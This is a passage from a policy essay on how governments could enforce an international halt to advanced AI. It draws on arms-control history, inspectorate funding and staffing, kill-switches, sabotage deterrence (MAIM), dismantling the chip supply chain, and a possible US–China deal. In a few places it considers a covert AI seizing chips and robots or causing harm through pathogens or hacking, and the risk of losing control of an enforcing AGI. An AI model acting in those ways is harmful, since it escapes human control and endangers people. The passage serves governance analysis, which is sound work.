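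American nuclear missile crews have perhaps the most similar job. Since the early 1960s they have sat in underground control centres, waiting for a launch order that has never come. They kept turning up, but in 2014 the Air Force implicated more than 90 officers at one base in Montana in cheating on their proficiency tests. Commanders were using perfect scores to decide promotions at the time. The Air Force then changed the tests to pass or fail and offered the crews extra pay.

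Leaders can abolish the whole system, so they need a stronger reason than a salary to keep it going. Fear of a rival country may last longer than fear of AI. An American president who doubted that superintelligence was dangerous might still want inspectors in Chinese data centres, and would have to accept Chinese inspectors in return.

### How long have other agreements lasted?

| Agreement | In force | Why it lasted or failed |
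|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), with IAEA inspections | Since 1970 | Nearly every state belongs, and members get help with civilian nuclear power. North Korea left after 17 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Since 1997 | Most armies had little use for the weapons. Syria joined in 2013 but went on using them |
| US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) | 1988–2019 | The United States accused Russia of cheating and left |
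| START and New START, on long-range nuclear weapons | 1994–2009 and 2011–2026 | Russia suspended New START during the war in Ukraine, and nobody replaced it |
| Iran nuclear agreement of 2015 | January 2016 to May 2018 | A new American president left |

Counting START and New START as one, these five agreements have lasted a combined 150 years or so, and three have collapsed. At one collapse every 50 years, an agreement would have a 67 per cent chance of lasting 20 years and a 45 per cent chance of lasting 40. But the two that remain have many members, while an AI agreement would depend mainly on the United States and China. The three that collapsed each depended on the United States and one adversary, and they lasted about 21 years on average. At that rate, an agreement would have a 38 per cent chance of lasting 20 years and a 14 per cent chance of lasting 40. Three cases are far too few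 for precise odds, but a plan that needs an agreement to last 40 years would be unlikely to succeed.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) covers 128 arms-control agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40 per cent provide for no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The most durable inspection systems began when rivals had a great deal to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. Those conditions would hold for an AI agreement in its first years, but perhaps not after 25 years without incident.

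### Money and attention

In August 2007 an American ground crew in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which carried them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours. Official reviews found that the Air Force had let its attention to nuclear weapons decline since the Cold War.

An enforcement agency could guard against this by planting violations, such as an undeclared rack of chips, and publishing how many its inspectors found. The US Department of Homeland Security has tested airport screeners this way. In 2015, only 14 years after the attacks of September 11, its undercover testers reportedly got mock weapons and explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Such a result is embarrassing, but legislators can act on it before a real failure occurs.

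An enforcement agency can run short of money even when nobody disputes that its work matters. From the mid-1980s until 2003, IAEA members mostly held the agency's regular budget flat after inflation, although it had a growing amount of nuclear material to monitor. The agency came to depend on voluntary contributions, especially from the United States.

Licence fees would protect an AI inspectorate from yearly budget fights, but they would also give it a financial interest in there being more chips in the world. An endowment would avoid that. If it earned 3 per cent a year above inflation, it would need about $217 billion to fund the middle budget of $6.5 billion a year indefinitely, which is less than half of what American data-centre builders spend in a year. A later legislature could still take the money back.

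### Skill and independence

In the 2000s the United States began refurbishing some of its nuclear warheads and found that it no longer knew how to make one of their materials, code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and nearly all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Relearning the process delayed the refurbishment by at least a year.

During a long halt, the people who had worked on frontier training runs would retire. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that arms-control diplomacy already needs more help from AI researchers. The coalition could keep its staff in practice by having one team hide a supervised training run, below the legal limit, while another team looked for it. It could also keep logs and sensor readings from the large runs of the 2020s for new staff to study.

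Skilled inspectors may still become too friendly with the companies they inspect. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the Minerals Management Service both regulated American offshore drilling and collected revenue from it. Investigators found that some inspectors had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. After the spill, the government split the agency so that the people responsible for safety no longer collected the revenue.

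Moving inspectors around makes such friendships harder to form. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has limited its resident inspectors to about seven years at one plant. The chemical weapons organisation has limited most professional staff to seven years of total employment, so it regularly loses people it has trained. An AI inspectorate would probably do better to rotate people between sites and keep them for a full career. Pairing an American inspector with a Chinese one would also help, since an owner would have to win over both.

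Companies could also influence the politicians above the inspectors. Barnett expects restraint to become harder as businesses, armies and individual users come to depend on AI, and expects AI companies to use their growing wealth to lobby against restrictions. They might use their own systems for propaganda too, and one AI company has apparently already funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. Strict rules on gifts to inspectors would do little to prevent this, so the agency would need powers that a single minister friendly to the companies could not remove.

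Enforcement in China could weaken for different political reasons. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* concludes that a treaty proposed by the campaign group ControlAI would probably struggle there because it makes unrealistic assumptions about how a one-party state works. For example, an inspectorate that relied on independent courts might be powerless in China even if it were strong in the United States. This is another reason to have foreign inspectors on site.

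### Members that leave or cheat

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. It announced in March 1993 that it would leave, then suspended the decision one day before the three-month notice ran out. When it left in January 2003, it said it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a bomb less than four years later. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), but North Korea has kept building bombs.

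Inspections can also stop long before an agreement ends. Under the INF treaty, they stopped in 2001, as planned. American officials say that Russia began testing a banned missile later that decade, but Russia denies it. Under New START, the United States and Russia suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, so inspectors worked for only nine of the treaty's 15 years. A travel ban would be less disruptive to resident inspectors and automatic sensors than to visiting inspectors.

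New START's limits expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump declined a Russian offer to keep to them for another year (Arms Control Association, *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, 2026). The American government wanted a new agreement that covered all of Russia's nuclear weapons and took account of China's build-up, according to the Center for Global Security Research (2026). By then the two countries could no longer separate arms control from their other disputes. Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that the United States had suspended talks on strategic stability in 2022, and that Russia had used arms control to send political signals. Any crisis over Taiwan would put an AI agreement at risk in the same way.

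The Iran agreement failed even though inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. President Obama had not submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, so his successor could leave without asking anyone. Ratification might have made leaving politically harder, but it is weak protection by itself. The Senate had approved both the INF treaty and the 1972 treaty on missile defence, and American presidents still withdrew from them. Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026) reports that some strategists had come to see these treaties as too constraining.

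Members are more likely to stay if they would lose something by leaving. The NPT offers civilian nuclear technology, and the MIRI draft would offer access to permitted AI. Chemical weapons are a less encouraging comparison, because armies could give them up without losing much, whereas advanced AI would probably become more tempting every year.

China might sign because it is behind and would benefit from enforced parity. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China gains most by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. This is a good reason to inspect China closely. It also suggests that China's reasons for staying could weaken as it caught up, and that the United States might leave if it thought the agreement was helping China catch up. In Gan's model, a growing stock of chips would also shorten the time available to respond to cheating.

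### Rules and equipment that fall behind

Soviet chemists began developing the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals did not include them until 2020. The convention already banned any poison made as a weapon, but the lists determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely look for. Members added the agents only after someone used one in an English city in 2018, an attack the British government blamed on Russian operatives.

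An AI agreement would need to change its rules much faster. The MIRI draft therefore lets the coalition's technical body revise definitions and methods unless the Executive Council vetoes the change. It also requires a full review every three years, rather than every five as under the NPT. Any amendment to the main text needs consensus on the Council, so members could not easily weaken it, but the United States or China could also block a tighter limit that the other thought urgent. The draft could reduce this problem by lowering the training limit automatically each year unless both countries agreed to keep it.

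Monitoring equipment also has to be upgraded. The nuclear test-ban organisation's stations may miss tests with a tiny yield, so *The CTBT at 30*, from the Arms Control Association, suggests installing instruments at the experimental sites. AI inspectors might also need closer and more intrusive sensors as operators learned to fool the existing ones. If neither side trusted the sensors, the last resort would still be to switch off the chips.

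### Making it hard to leave

The MIRI draft has no end date. It requires 12 months' notice to leave, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues could not readily find a precedent for making a departing state give up its chips.

North Korea shows why such a rule would be useful. From 1994 it kept about 8,000 spent fuel rods under IAEA seal. In December 2002 it broke the seals and expelled the inspectors, then extracted enough plutonium from the rods for several bombs. If the rods had gone abroad in 1994, it would have had to start again. The same reasoning suggests that a state leaving an AI agreement should hand over its chips at the start of the notice period. In 12 months, the 116,000 chips in the Grok 4 example could repeat that training run three times.

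Finke recommends only four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement suddenly began to build a data centre large enough to catch up, members would need to be able to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead. But such short notice would also give the remaining members little time to check on a state leaving for worse reasons.

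Besides mutual shut-off switches, Scher and colleagues suggest two safeguards against a state that refuses to hand anything over. Chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences, or governments could put data centres in third countries, where other governments could seize or destroy them. The draft includes none of these three safeguards.

Licences would protect against neglect better than a switch, because unlicensed chips would stop even if the enforcement agency had fallen apart, while somebody has to decide to use a switch, perhaps during a crisis. But either method would let one government threaten the other's hospitals, banks and companies during an unrelated dispute. Each government would also look for a way to disable the lock on its own chips, and over 40 years one of them might find it.

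### A long pause or a short one?

*Plan A* assumes that the agreement will not last. Friedman reports that its analysis gives a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. At the same yearly rate, an agreement would have a 27 per cent chance of surviving intact for 20 years and a 7 per cent chance for 40. These odds are worse than those from the arms-control record, partly because they count serious impairment as well as collapse.

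Astral Codex Ten concludes that governments should get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two. They would let AI reach roughly the level of the best human experts, keep it in guarded data centres and use it to work out how to align more powerful AI. Waiting also leaves the world exposed to other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

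Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. In their view, nobody knows how hard alignment is, and early AGIs may be neither trustworthy nor able to solve it quickly. They would lift the restrictions only after something like years of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Governments could end a long halt early if alignment turned out to be easy.

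The two sides differ mainly about what the extra years are worth. If a halt planned for 40 years collapses after 15, the world has still gained 15 years to prepare. A member of the AI Futures Project objects that the time may be wasted if researchers can study only old models, because their findings may not apply to later ones. The same writer guesses that the chance of a great future is 95 per cent with a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50 per cent with ten years of crude limits on computing power, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. These guesses come from someone who prefers the plan, but they show how much of the case for *Plan A* depends on good management.

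According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project would prefer the longer pause, Plan S, to the extent that the agreement is stable and building more capable AI early is unhelpful or dangerous. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant proposed a compromise that would let algorithms improve but heavily restrict the supply of chips, and guessed that this might gain 15 to 30 years.

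Finke suggests a different compromise, a pause of fixed length during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey specifies conditions for ending its restrictions. A known end date would make signing easier, but companies would prepare to race as soon as the pause ended.

### What if chips pile up during the pause?

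*Plan A* lets the world's stock of chips keep growing, partly so that developers have enough compute for safer but less efficient methods. Forethought compares this to holding back a fire at the city gates while filling the city with dry wood. The 15.7 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 could in principle repeat Grok 4's training run in about 18 hours if they all worked together. The 200 million that *Plan A* projects for the start of 2029 could do it in 83 minutes, and the stock would keep growing through the 2030s. Forethought also points out that more companies and countries would have the chips and methods they need to join a race.

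The AI Futures Project's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the other country's forces could quickly reach them. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips at these sites before the other could capture them. Each would keep a smaller, agreed reserve of chips to fall back on. The group chose sites that their owners could not defend because an owner who could hold on to the chips might fight for them.

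*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that international agreements are supposed to let states settle disputes without threats, while *Plan A* offers little more than bargaining under threat. States would also hesitate to sign an agreement under which a failed negotiation could destroy more of their property every year. The hosts, Canada and Mongolia, would have reason to hesitate too, because they would be agreeing to a possible invasion.

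The explosives or other equipment for destroying the chips would have to work in a crisis, after perhaps a decade of waiting, and nobody could fully test them on chips in use. A false alarm could destroy hardware worth trillions of dollars. Even a fully successful demolition would leave copies of the weights elsewhere, along with published methods that governments had banned. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *Plan A*, accepts that building more data centres is a good idea only if rapid progress brings large benefits and both verification and destruction are reliable.

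The production cap in the MIRI draft would limit the build-up, but existing chips and factories would remain. After several quiet decades, governments might be less willing to act against a country that broke out, even if the sensors still worked.

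## What is the smallest intervention that would do the same job?

Stopping a rogue AGI project requires noticing it, cutting its power or taking its chips, and checking that it stays stopped. The middle budget of $6.5 billion a year pays for all three steps by putting inspectors at almost every site with large numbers of AI chips. A smaller design might do the same with fewer people or without a treaty.

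There are four main alternatives to full inspection. States could threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, or they could get rid of AI chips and the factories that make them. The United States and China could police each other and put pressure on everyone else. Or somebody could build a powerful AI and use it to stop the rest. The table compares rough estimates for each alternative with those for full inspection.

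| Design | Rogue actors it could stop | For how long | Cost to governments | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of sabotage | States with large, visible projects | Months to some years | $0.9 billion a year | A well-protected project, or a war |
| Removing chips and factories | Nearly all | A decade or more | $2 billion a year, plus up to $1.2 trillion once | Hidden chips and better algorithms |
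| US–China deal on large sites | Companies, weaker states and perhaps each other | Two to nine years | $1.9 billion a year | A quarrel between the two, or better algorithms |
| Enforcement by advanced AI | All, if the AI obeys | Indefinitely | Unknown | The AI itself, or an attack before it is ready |
| Full inspection | All but the smallest and best hidden | Until home computers are powerful enough | $6.5 billion a year at first, plus $20 billion once | Better algorithms, or members leaving |

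### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call the first design mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. If one state raced towards superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it would dominate them or lose control of the AI, so they would disable the project before it was finished. A state that expected this would have little reason to start.

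The attacks would become more severe in stages. Spies would start by reading the developers' messages. Saboteurs might then spoil training runs or make chips fail more often, which the developers could mistake for bad luck. Open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants would follow, then missiles, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Building underground would be a poor defence. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to take three to five times as long as an ordinary data centre and to raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike during construction.

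This design needs no inspectors, and intelligence agencies already do much of the work. If it took the middle case's 1,500 intelligence analysts, another 1,500 people to prepare attacks, and a fifth more for administration, the staff would cost about $900 million a year.

However, the threat works only on an opponent with a large project to lose. A government would still need police to stop a company on its own soil, and its spies might never notice a small group running stolen weights on sixteen chips. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also want states to track chips and guard model weights, which makes their full plan larger than the threat alone.

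Even against states, the threat may fail. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers a case where the United States leads in AI and China is the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, there is a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is about 25 per cent.

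MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Iran lost about 11 per cent of its centrifuges at Natanz to Stuxnet. If an attack destroyed 11 per cent of the chips in the Grok 4 example, the 100-day run would take 112 days. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace.

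The saboteur also has to know when to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest acting when a rival hands AI research over entirely to AI systems. But companies automate research bit by bit, and a foreign spy would struggle to tell when the handover was complete. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the trigger is a nuclear attack. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) also argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal assumes. Inspections would help, but MIRI points out that the reasoning is circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage but need inspections to know when to threaten it.

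In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Mazarr also fears "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near paranoia.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also think a vague threat can deter. For example, American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test where that threshold lies. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

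Another objection, from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), is that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as it would if rivals destroyed the project, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force such a state to spend money on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

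Their first reply is fair, because superpowers would probably not calmly watch each other race, with or without a theory of deterrence. But it only shows that MAIM may be better than an uncontrolled race, and enforcement needs to meet a higher standard. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope that MAIM will hold for "some years", until states can move to something they can verify better.

Barnett and Scher note that MAIM also requires developers to have computer security strong enough to keep criminals from stealing their models, but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage their work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if security became too good, rival states could threaten a project only with missiles.

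Mazarr would rather drop the threats, arguing that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment will give one country total dominance. Mazarr therefore recommends that the United States keep up with China, make its own society and data centres harder to damage, and promise not to attack Chinese AI projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend greater resilience, partly to avoid disrupting American progress. These measures might well make war less likely, but dispersed, hidden and well-defended data centres would be much harder for anyone to shut down.

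### Getting rid of the chips

MIRI would keep the idea of deterrence but act earlier, when a state builds an advanced chip factory or gathers a large number of chips. Spies can detect these more easily than a change in how a company does research. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* goes further and proposes eliminating both the chips and the factories. It presents this as a way to avoid choosing between a government that spies on everyone and a world in which terrorists have dangerous AI.

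The physical work would be small compared with its effect. The lithography machines that print the finest circuits are the size of a school bus and weigh 200 tons, and only a few hundred exist. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than ten years to rebuild the supply chain. A milder version would stop only the production of AI chips, sparing phones and other products, but a government that broke the agreement could resume production much sooner.

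Closing the factories would also leave the existing chips in use, about 37 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 by the earlier estimate. Nobody knows how long they would last. At the replacement rate used earlier, about half a per cent would fail each year, but one supporter of dismantling thinks most would break after about five years of use. If half of the surviving chips failed every five years, 2.3 million would still work after 20 years, enough for 20 projects like the Grok 4 example. The stock would not fall below the 116,000 needed for one such project until year 42. Enforcers would therefore have to collect the old chips as well.

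If governments shut down every AI data centre, they could drop the site inspectors, verification engineers and sensors from the middle budget, which would fall to about $2 billion a year. But compensating the owners could cost nearly $1.2 trillion, which would take about 270 years to recover from the $4.5 billion saved each year. People would also lose most of the AI services they already use.

Any chips that escaped the search would give their owner a bigger advantage than under *Plan A*. But the same supporter of dismantling thinks spies would be more than 70 per cent likely to find a covert project, and that governments willing to blow up their own lithography machines would then bomb it. They also argue that *Plan A* is more vulnerable, because a secretly built AI could take over some of the world's many chips and robots. Without them, it would first have to build an industry, which satellites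 could see.

That argument is strong if the AI needs an army of drones, but weak if it could do enough damage with a pathogen or by hacking. Another commenter doubted that fear alone would stop the United States and China from cheating, since each would still gain power from having a slightly better AI than the agreement allowed.

Dismantling the industry would not remove the algorithms people already know, and every later improvement in algorithms would still make sixteen hidden H100s more useful.

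### Two governments instead of many

A worldwide coalition would need dozens of governments to sign, pass laws and admit inspectors. The United States and China could start without the others. Barnett thinks an agreement between them is plausible because they lead in both AI and world politics, and each could bring in its allies.

The United States and China together have most of the world's AI chips. The earlier estimates put 75 per cent of the world's AI compute in the United States and about 2 million H100-equivalents in China. If those estimates are right, about 1.9 million of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that existed in late 2025 were elsewhere. That is enough for 16 projects like the Grok 4 example, so the two governments could not ignore other countries. They could threaten to cut those countries off from trade, finance and replacement chips. They would also need Taiwan and the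 Netherlands to help control the supply of chips and lithography machines.

Russia would be harder to pressure because it has nuclear weapons. But Delaney thinks Russia cannot compete in AI, so it might prefer a halt by the two leaders to a race it would lose.

Leaving out countries other than the United States and China would save little money. If 200 of the 1,000 sites in the middle case are in those countries, not inspecting them would save about $0.7 billion a year. Leaving these countries out would mainly save negotiating time.

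The two governments would save more by watching only chip factories and sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. This would take about 7,000 people, roughly the staff of the low case, and cost $1.9 billion a year. A cluster just below the limit would need more than three years to repeat the Grok 4 run, so leaving such clusters unwatched would not matter much at first. But within two to nine years, depending on how fast algorithms improved, the same cluster could get the same result in 100 days.

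A US–China deal covering large sites is therefore probably the smallest intervention that would reliably bring inspectors and police to a large rogue project today. It would not stop a small group that already had a dangerous model's weights, and the two governments would have to keep expanding it as training got cheaper.

The two governments would also have to want to continue the arrangement. Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rule when its leaders, technology or relative power change. Each government would have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, and trust the people who settled disputes. Barnett says the arrangement would get harder if AI development spread to more countries, or if fewer states sided with either power. A war between the two would end it and give both a stronger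 motive to build advanced AI.

### Letting an AI do the enforcing

*Pivotal Act Intentions* criticises the original pivotal act, in which the first team to build a safe AGI would do the enforcing. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggested a gentler method than burning everyone's GPUs. The AGI would work out how to run copies of human minds on computers, and thousands of very fast copies of the best thinkers would track the world's AI projects and stop the dangerous ones individually.

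Of the four designs, only this one might get easier as chips and algorithms improve. Human inspectors have more sites to visit as training gets cheaper, but an AI could run more copies of itself. It might even find a small group with stolen weights.

An AGI would still need time and physical equipment. One sceptic argued that even a brilliant AI would need people to build its factories and machines, and that the nearest government would probably seize it as soon as its existence became known. Rival governments might act sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues consider an American project to build superintelligence in a desert compound, where many of the researchers are Chinese nationals. Chinese satellites could easily find the site, and China could attack it before the AI was ready.

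Using advanced AI to enforce a halt would require somebody to first build the kind of AI that enforcement is meant to prevent. Barnett and Scher consider a scenario in which the American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development worldwide. They rate the risks of losing control of the AI, of war and of lasting authoritarian rule as high. For an international halt, they rate the risk of lasting authoritarian rule as medium and the other two as low.

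Whether to take that gamble now depends on how quickly waiting makes it safer. Suppose an AGI built today would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and conventional enforcement has a 1 per cent chance each year of letting one happen. Waiting a year then lowers the total risk only if alignment research reduces the 10 per cent to less than 9.1 per cent (1 − 0.90/0.99). The numbers are illustrative, but they show why the case for a long halt depends on continued progress in alignment research.

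A weaker AI could do part of the job with much less risk. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting one read a data centre's code and commands on site and report only whether the operator is building a banned model. It could replace some inspectors, though both governments would have to trust it.

### Cheap steps that keep the options open

Governments can prepare for most of these designs before they choose one. Barnett recommends several steps that would not halt AI development:

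- find out where existing chips are, at home and abroad, and crack down on smuggling
- require new chips to prove their location in order to work
- encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips
- keep the chip supply chain concentrated, by refusing to sell chip-making equipment to countries unlikely to accept inspections later
- pay for research into ways of monitoring chips
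- make developers report their models' abilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips
- exchange information with China, such as the locations of large data centres

The first two would cost very little. By the earlier rule of thumb, the world has about 2,900 sites with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents. Registering them at 40 staff hours each would take about 66 people a year and cost $16 million. The location checks would cost at most about $14 million a year on the earlier estimate, though chip makers would also have to make the checks hard to defeat.

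The argument for doing only this much for now is that governments would give up little while they learned how dangerous AI is. A government that already knew where the chips were could start a halt without first spending months looking for them. If superintelligence arrives as gradually as Mazarr expects, early accidents might also persuade governments to act while they still could.

Barnett's analysis also provides the best argument that these steps would come too late. It lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates only four as reversible and five as almost impossible to reverse. Two of those five are better algorithms and new kinds of AI that need much less compute. The other three are training a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing it, and releasing one that can spread by itself. A chip registry would not prevent any of the five. AI companies are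 already trying to automate their research.

The delay would also make many more projects possible. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the verification technology that the plan needs would take one to two years to develop. If governments spent two years preparing, from the end of 2026, without limiting research or chip sales, the world's stock of chips would grow from 37 million H100-equivalents to 200 million on the earlier projections. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the number of H100-equivalents needed to match Grok 4 in 100 days would fall from 116,000 to about 13,000. The world would then have enough chips for about 15,500 such projects, up from about 320.

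*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* accepts that tracking chips now may keep a later intervention possible, but its own plan depends on stopping AI development soon. It warns that later plans would be harder to carry out and more likely to fail, and would restrict people's freedom more.

The cheap steps are worth taking in either case, because any later search would be much harder without them. Whether they are enough depends on governments getting a warning before somebody trains a dangerous model, so the reporting rule is especially urgent. But Barnett cautions that tests often miss important abilities, so even honest reports might give no warning.
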